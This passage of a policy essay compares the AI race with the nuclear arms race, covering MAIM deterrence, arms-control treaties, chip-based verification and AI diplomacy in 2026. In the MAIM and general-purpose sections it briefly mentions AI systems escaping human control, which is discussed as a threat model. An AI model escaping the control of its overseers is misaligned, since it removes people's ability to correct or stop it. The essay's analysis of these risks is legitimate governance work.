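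The nuclear comparison therefore gives some support to both sides. Four years of nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dominate, because it had few bombs and no reliable way to win a war with them. A software lead might be easier to use, especially in cyberattacks, which need no new factories. But a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump ahead, and there is no sign of one so far, since the best model changes from month to month. *Against racing to AGI* also treats it as an open question whether the first country to reach AGI could dominate its rivals.

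### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state may try to stop a rival that it believes is close to a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they want states to turn these threats into an orderly system that would deter such bids.

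The scheme relies on an escalation ladder, a series of steps that each side understands in advance. A state would start by spying on a rival's projects. It could then interfere secretly, for example by tampering with a training run, and later launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If those steps failed, it could bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have a chance to back down at each step.

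MAIM is stable only if data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say they are, because the largest contain billions of dollars' worth of equipment and give off too much heat to be buried easily. They advise states not to protect data centres in ways that would look like preparation for a breakout. McNamara had opposed heavy missile defences on similar grounds. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and using inspections to reduce the guesswork of spying.

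Despite its similar name, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes building an AI system, instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which are a closer precedent than MAD.

The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is mixed evidence for MAIM. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States held back from bombing the Soviet and Chinese programmes even before either country had the bomb, and no state has openly bombed the weapons plants of a rival that already had it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the lower steps of the ladder, spying and secret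 sabotage, are much more plausible than the upper ones.

### The objections to MAIM

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, examined the scheme in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence needs a red line that rivals must not cross, and he asks whether anyone could see this one. Automated research grows gradually out of the help that AI already gives programmers, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A recursion might also produce superintelligence before a rival could detect it and respond. He also finds the scheme circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

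Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that they think make MAD work.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | AI progress is gradual |
| Visible threat | Missiles show up in time to react | Developers may hide projects or how capable they are |
| Known attacker | Usually clear | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| Ability to respond survives | Very likely | Unknown |
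| Response works | Very likely | Sabotage may fail |
| Technology stays under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Not yet widespread |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on its own is a recognisable red line, and that such a recursion would, by most projections, take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. The point about vague threats is fair, but a blacked-out power grid is much easier to notice than a change in how a company does its research.

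They also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because sabotage can make a project fail without either. That answers part of the comparison with MAD. But anonymous sabotage fits poorly with the escalation ladder, since a state cannot use it to express growing alarm unless the rival knows who did it.

A further objection is that sabotage might only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the ones it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but did not stop it.

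Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND make a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. Suppose superintelligence is worth V to a state, sabotage would stop the project with probability q, and pressing on would cost C in money and damage. Pressing on is then worthwhile whenever

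(1 − q)V > C.

If the prize, V, is worth 100 and sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the state should continue unless the cost is more than 10. A larger prize means a rival has to threaten more damage to deter the state. Abecassis concludes that the threat would probably have to extend beyond AI projects, which would make it much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less threatening methods. If it pushes ahead and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that it is making a bid for dominance. MAIM may well slow a rival, but states that learn a rival is hostile still have to work out how they can safely respond.

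The attacker also has reason to hesitate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if they are unsure that superintelligence would be decisive. As long as governments treat AI training as normal business, a missile strike on a data centre would also look like an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger. They reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance.

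Mueller discusses preventive attack in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the AI race could cause a war only if leaders wanted to use force and also decided that it was worth the risk. A state can make a rival's leaders less likely to decide this by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering the rival some share of the benefits. Because the decision depends on what leaders believe, a false rumour of a breakthrough could be as dangerous as a real one. Mueller, his RAND colleague Zachary Burdette, and two co-authors had put their general view in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

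The critics disagree about what to do instead. Abecassis wants red lines much earlier, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, which outsiders could monitor. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could harden its data centres and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but doubt that it is clearly riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

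### Whether a faster race would be safer

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the prize for reaching AGI first is so large that deterrence no longer applies. Each side would launch an unsafe system to keep the other from launching first. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology may destroy them but fear defeat more.

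The argument works only if each side expects the other to launch, as in the stag hunt. If the rival is willing to wait, a launch with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe makes sense only for a government that values victory more than twice as highly as the present balance of power. The article also assumes that the winner takes everything, which Fearon disputes. A loser that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons keeps its sovereignty.

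Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, agrees that fear is the problem but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In her chapter of the RAND volume, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes in a crisis.

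Her case depends on the race being open as well as fast. She assumes that governments can see how much computing power rivals use and how their models perform in tests, even if the models stay secret. She also concedes that a state may refuse to share this information if it hopes to gain from secrecy, and that an AI's forecasts could be wrong. Brundage disagrees in the same volume, arguing that speed itself causes carelessness and crises. A state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first".

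The nuclear history Kreps uses supports her argument for openness better than her argument for speed. Faster missile programmes in the late 1950s fed fears of a missile gap, which satellite photographs ended. Missiles became less of a threat to peace once both sides could hide or protect enough of them to retaliate, which took most of another decade. If AI develops as fast as Kreps would like, governments will have much less time to find out what their rivals have or to protect their own ability to retaliate.

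## How the nuclear race was limited, and what could limit an AI race

Deterrence gave the nuclear powers a reason not to attack one another, but they kept building weapons. Treaties and, later, the end of the Cold War limited the buildup. The most ambitious plan for controlling the bomb came in 1946, when only the United States had it.

### The Baruch Plan

Early that year the State Department asked a panel of consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, soon to be chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, led the panel, and Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. Their proposal became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official the panel reported to. The panel did not believe inspection would be enough. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors visiting nationally run plants would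 have to guess how each government meant to use them.

The panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb, while nations kept harmless work such as medical research. This would make cheating obvious, because any national uranium enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants on their own territory.

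President Truman sent Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes his opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Baruch kept the Authority but added that violators would be punished, with no Security Council member able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the controls were working.

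Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty first to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls later. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The American plan would have opened Soviet mines and territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, whereas under Gromyko's plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's approach at the end of the year by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

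Explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which argues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have known how to make more, and the Soviet Union would not. If this explanation is right, a rival will reject any AI agreement that locks in the leader's advantage.

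Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are more struck by how far the idea of international control got. Normally nobody would take seriously a proposal to hand a country's best weapon to an international body. They think it became official policy because the bomb was so spectacular and the war had left international politics in crisis. But they call the support "tenuous and cynical", since a politician could safely praise international control while expecting Moscow to refuse it. They also blame secrecy for keeping officials from deliberating properly and for damaging trust between the countries.

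In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, written without his co-authors on the AI race, Matthew Rendall (2026) puts more weight on disagreement about the danger. He asks how a technology that threatens everyone gets adopted and then becomes permanent. According to his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, governments had built their defences around the bomb and giving it up had become difficult. Rendall calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how much harm it will do.

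Rendall adds that deterrence favors whoever is in office. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. A leader who serves four years runs a risk of about 4 percent, but over a century the risk is 63 percent. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the danger on to later ones. Many people expect AI to be different, with the danger ending once someone solves alignment, but Rendall doubts this because alignment may need constant work and may not stay solved. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, describes the same trap more generally. Uncertainty blocks strong agreements while a technology is new, and by the time the uncertainty has eased, societies depend on the technology.

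The timing of the Soviet programme favours Rendall's explanation over the argument about fairness. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so a more generous offer would probably have failed too. This is also a problem for *Cold War to Code War*, in which the campaign group ControlAI presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to the Cold War's nuclear close calls. At least one of the two governments the plan depended on did not want it.

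### What the treaties counted

The Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into taking smaller steps. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban all tests, but seismometers could not be used to reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow only three. So the three governments banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the others' territory, and underground tests remained legal.

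Later negotiators also fitted the limits to what they could check.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | Their own aircraft, sensors and satellites | Fallout fell, but both superpowers tested more often underground than they had before the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear material in states without the bomb | International inspectors | Nine states have the bomb today; Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
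| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | Neither side built a nationwide defence while the treaty lasted |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen at about their existing number | Satellites | Launchers levelled off, but warheads multiplied |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |
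| START I, 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers a side, counted as carrying 6,000 warheads | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspectors | Long-range warheads fell by more than two fifths by 2001 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to build one and gets help with nuclear power in return. The five also promise to negotiate an end to the arms race. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the others by bookkeeping. For each plant they calculate

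material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock,

and compare the answer with the amount needed for a bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This works well for a small reactor but less well for a large plant. If a factory separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the possible error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore adds seals, cameras and surprise visits. Even so, it missed a large secret programme in Iraq before 1991 because it was inspecting only the sites that Iraq had declared. It has since asked states for wider rights to look for undeclared ones, and many have agreed.

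According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers' ability to destroy each other made the NPT possible after the Baruch Plan had failed. Neither superpower could hope to keep the bomb to itself, and both preferred that nobody else get it. Mutual assured destruction also explains the 1972 limit on missile defences, which was based on an argument McNamara made in 1967.

The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when President Nixon signed the agreements in Moscow in 1972. Less than three weeks earlier, American planes had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The agreements worked partly because each side could check the other's compliance by satellite, without inspectors. Each promised not to hide its missiles or interfere with the other's satellites. But satellite images showed only the number of silos, not how many warheads each missile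 carried. The negotiators froze the number of silos, and both sides competed by fitting more warheads to each missile.

The Soviet Union first accepted regular inspections at its missile bases under Mikhail Gorbachev. The INF Treaty was fairly easy to check because it banned a whole class of missile, so a single one in the field would prove a violation. The hardest place to check was a factory at Votkinsk, which made a permitted missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the factory for years and checked what came out of its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty required both sides to destroy their missiles of the banned class but let them keep the warheads. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile.

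### How much of the fall the treaties explain

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by about 58,000 warheads since their peak in 1986. Based on estimates for the two superpowers, only about 10,000 of these were gone by 1990. The other five sixths went after the Berlin Wall fell. When START I came into force in December 1994, the American stockpile had already shrunk by almost half since 1990, to 10,979 warheads.

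Much of that drop followed two promises that nobody verified. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts in October. Both men feared that Soviet warheads might fall into the wrong hands as the country broke up, and neither expected a war in Europe any longer.

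The strategist Colin Gray concluded from this kind of history that arms control is a paradox, because the rivals who most need an agreement are the least able to reach one. His argument holds for deep cuts but less well for caps, such as those agreed in 1972, and for measures against accidents, such as the hotline. Enemies could agree on these because they gave up little that they still thought useful.

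### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which satellites could not do. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume after Russia invaded Ukraine, so each country was relying on its own intelligence well before the treaty expired.

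According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides negotiated a new treaty. Trump refused, and his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that included China. China has been adding warheads quickly. Kommersant's *Три в уме*, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts China's arsenal at 620 usable warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. The Institute's estimate for China three years earlier was 410.

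China has long said that it will accept limits only after the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Its position resembles the Soviet one in 1946, because a cap at present numbers would leave China permanently far behind. An equal cap at the American level would let China expand its arsenal sixfold. Russia also asks that any wider agreement count the roughly 290 French and 225 British warheads.

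On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and laid out no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were hard for him to make. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut first. The omission may be a small opening, although Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, describes the Chinese position as unchanged.

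The proposed next steps are modest. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before missile tests. The United States and Russia already do this, as do Russia and China, and China gave the United States notice of tests in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to pass that number even if it loads every launcher it has. It could therefore accept the cap without giving anything up, much as the superpowers did in 1972.

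### Chips in place of uranium

Limiting AI in the same way requires something to count, and most proposals would count chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz discusses, is named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and deny chips to countries that did not join.

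Chips are harder to find than uranium because enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can detect with swabs, while chips can be moved without leaving any. In 2025 American prosecutors charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. A laboratory can also rent chips in another country and train a model on them over the internet, which has no equivalent in uranium enrichment. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted this kind of remote access for Chinese users.

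The amount of computation needed for a given result also keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut it roughly threefold a year, so a limit on computation would have to tighten every year to keep forbidding the same thing. Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about as many as Grok 4 took, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Finishing in 100 days takes about 145,000 chips, which fill a data centre too large to overlook. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the same model would need about 5,400 chips after three years and 600 after five, even if chips did not improve. The plutonium needed for a bomb has shrunk far less since 1945.

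Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors who arrive after the training have little left to control, because copies of the model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) examines whether these difficulties would make an AI treaty unworkable, by comparing what such a treaty would need with the record of verifying three kinds of nuclear agreement. Baker concludes that if governments prepare, verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips should be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. To prepare, governments would need to give inspectors an affordable way to check what a chip has been used for without learning the owner's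 secrets. They would also need to set up a system of checks early, even if it is incomplete, with the authority to close its gaps quickly if governments later want to.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such a check could work. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the run. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a country's chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from that run. The sample is useful only if the inspectors know where all the chips are, and nobody has that information today.

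Baker's conclusion is convincing for very large training runs, which were the main way to improve a model when he wrote. Since then, developers have also improved models considerably by letting them reason for longer when they answer, and that computation looks like the computation used to serve ordinary customers. A treaty based on his advice would probably catch an attempt to build the largest model in the world, but it would be much less useful against a smaller developer copying the leaders' methods a year or two later.

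### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023, OpenAI leaders called for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Hatz collects several objections to the proposal. Ian Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect. Others note that private companies develop most AI, that experts disagree about the dangers, and that the technology changes faster than an agency could write rules for it.

A more basic difficulty is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open some civilian plants to the agency, but it has never limited their arsenals. In AI, the countries most in need of inspection are the United States and China, which correspond to the nuclear powers. For them the better precedent is START, under which two rivals inspected each other. An agency might still be useful for other countries. However, in a 2024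 paper that Hatz reviews, Emery-Xu and co-authors warn that a club of advanced states would deepen the division between countries that have the technology and those that do not. They favour reviving the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control instead, but admit that it has no modern precedent and would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

The IAEA also took decades to gain its powers. It opened in 1957 with few of them, gained its main inspecting role through the NPT in the 1970s, and began to acquire the right to look for undeclared sites only in 1997. Supporters of an AI agency can take some comfort from the fact that a weak body became stronger, but this took forty years, and they think they have far fewer. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could speed up the process by helping to monitor arms control agreements, provided that both sides trusted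 the monitoring system.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

The nuclear limits that lasted depended on three conditions: both sides feared the same danger, each could count what was being limited, and neither expected to win by continuing the race. Efforts in 2026 to limit an AI race have made more progress toward a shared fear of the danger than toward the other two conditions.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see more than any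 satellite, so they would provide some independent checking. But they would have no agreed limit to check against, and a company could remove them.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It covers the main American developers, which could ease the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless domestic rival. However, it is voluntary, has no legal force and does not bind any Chinese company. It too lacks a baseline for auditors to measure against.

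The agreements with China are the closest to nuclear precedent. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, both printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese write "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

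The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to report nuclear accidents to each other. Rivals can agree to it early because it requires no counting and neither side has to give up its lead. But a government that receives a warning still has to believe it, and a government that has lost control of its AI may be too embarrassed to call. Comparing tests will be harder. In research summarised by Hatz, Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets.

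After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second description is much narrower, since armies already use software to pick out targets in actions far smaller than a major operation. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi said in broader and vaguer terms that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets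 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

This promise would be very hard to verify, even if the two governments wrote it down. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army can switch from one to the other by changing the software. The promise may still be worth having, as the unverified nuclear withdrawals of 1991 were, but those came when the rivalry was ending and both governments had their own reasons to want the weapons gone.

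Relations between Washington and Beijing have eased in some respects. American and Chinese officers met twice in November, once in Washington to discuss crisis communication and once in Shanghai to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. But the announcements made by early December set no limits on computing power, training or model releases. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

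Control over chips is the one tool that could support a limit, but at present the United States uses it to compete with China. The Commerce Department issued its new restrictions three days before the summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The NPT offered help with nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb, but the American chip rules offer China nothing for holding back. The rules also encourage China to make its own chips, which a system for tracking chips from Taiwan would not cover. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

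Alarm within the United States is growing. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. He had once warned Congress that China was outspending America on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. But when Bessent announced the agreement on military AI, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The superpowers capped their missiles after concluding that being ahead no longer made them safer, and the American government does not yet believe that about AI.

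## Whether a general-purpose technology can be compared with a weapon

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for inventions like steam power and electricity, which people improve for decades and use across the whole economy, and many economists include AI. The main objection to comparing AI with nuclear missiles is that AI lacks the properties that let the superpowers cap missiles. Each missile was only a weapon, belonged to a government and stayed where that government put it. By contrast, the same language model can help a hospital, a bank and an army. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to anyone who pays, and anyone who gets hold of a model can copy it for almost nothing.

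If the objection is right, an AI arms race has no clear weapon. Nobody can count the weapons, because the same program can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and how. Governments also can't offer to give up these programs, because they don't own them and their economies have begun to rely on them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz, 2025) argues that a nuclear framework "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. These differences are real, but each undermines only some of the conclusions people draw from the nuclear race.

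### How much of AI is military

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, still thinks military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put it at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. Nuclear weapons accounted for about 29 percent of all American military spending between 1940 and 1996, according to *Atomic Audit*.

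Scharre calls America's rivalry with China an adoption competition. In his view, getting a technology first, or having the best version, usually matters less to an army than working out how to use it. In 1940, for example, France had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many had thicker armour. But France spread most of its tanks among its infantry, while Germany massed its own in armoured divisions and gave them radios.

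Defence budgets are a better measure of a nuclear race than of an AI race. The American government paid for nearly everything in the nuclear race, but it can wait for companies to develop an AI model and then buy it. One percent of the defence budget is between $8 billion and $9 billion, while Alphabet and Meta together spent $163 billion on capital investments in 2025. Most of that money has no military purpose, but it pays for chips and models that a government could put to military use in an emergency. Scharre's figure shows that Washington is not yet arming heavily with AI, but it doesn't show how quickly Washington could do so.

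Scharre also fears an arms race in speed. Since the 1980s warships have carried air defences with an automatic mode, because missiles can arrive too fast for a crew to respond. He expects machine control to expand over several decades until thousands of drones on each side react to one another. A commander who kept people in charge of each shot would then lose to one who did not, even if the faster machines made worse decisions. Stock markets have already gone through this change. In May 2010 automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down about 9 percent within minutes. Exchanges have since strengthened the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far, but nobody can halt a war in the same way.

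Armies could race to make their systems act faster with hardly any effect on their budgets, since an army can remove a human check by changing software. This would still be an arms race in the ordinary sense. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that the competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, but that it could contain one in military applications. So there is still a danger that armies will rush unsafe systems into use, even though the military share of AI is small.

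### What many uses change

A state that scraps a warhead gives up one means of deterring an attack, but scrapping its AI chips would also mean losing medical research, software and tax revenue. States would therefore lose far more from a general ban on AI than from a ban on warheads, and the AI ban would attract fewer supporters.

States can still compete over a technology that has many uses, and they can still agree to limit its military use. Steel went into bridges and railways as well as the battleships of 1914, and in 1922 the main naval powers agreed to cap their battleships without limiting steel. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but the German army used it as a poison gas in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for peaceful or other permitted purposes and their quantities fit those purposes.

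*Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI. Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who once worked on nuclear plans, concedes that AI has no equivalent of plutonium and proposes limiting its dangerous uses rather than the technology itself. Someone would have to define those uses, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) calls definitions both annoying and critical in nuclear verification.

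Limits on use could restrain a government or a criminal, but a system that escaped control would ignore them. People who fear such an escape want to stop anyone from building systems above some level of ability, whatever the purpose. That ban would sacrifice fairly little if narrower programs can find new drugs and run factories. But if AI's largest benefits come from the most general systems, it would sacrifice a great deal, and rivals would have more reason to cheat.

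The objection also understates the uses of nuclear technology. A warhead has one use, but nuclear fission also supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity. Several of the studies in Hatz's review draw on reactor safety instead of weapons. One proposal would make AI developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold before they proceed, as modern nuclear regulation does. Others borrow from the systems that nuclear plants use to report accidents and near misses, or from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for damage, caps the amount and requires insurance. These proposals don't depend on an arms race, so a government could adopt them even if no other country had AI.

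### Who would have to be restrained

Two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that private development makes AI much harder to govern than the bomb. They wrote that states designed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while the companies developing AI have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate. Minval Politika carried the essay in Russian translation.

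Private firms also did much of the work on the first atomic bombs. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. But the government owned the plants and took everything they produced. In 1946 Congress made a public commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and companies could not own reactor fuel until 1964. The government can therefore control work done by private firms, at least when it is the only customer.

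In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues that private ownership is a reason to control AI like nuclear technology. He cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has said the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, rather than aeroplanes, which inspection and engineering standards can make safe enough. Daalder asks why a technology remains almost unregulated when its own makers describe it this way. Amodei's distinction partly answers the general-purpose objection, because a government could treat most AI like aircraft and only the strongest systems like uranium. But Congress took over atomic energy before any company had sold it to the public, whereas AI companies already have customers, shareholders and competitors in many countries, and nobody can take back a model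 once a developer has published it.

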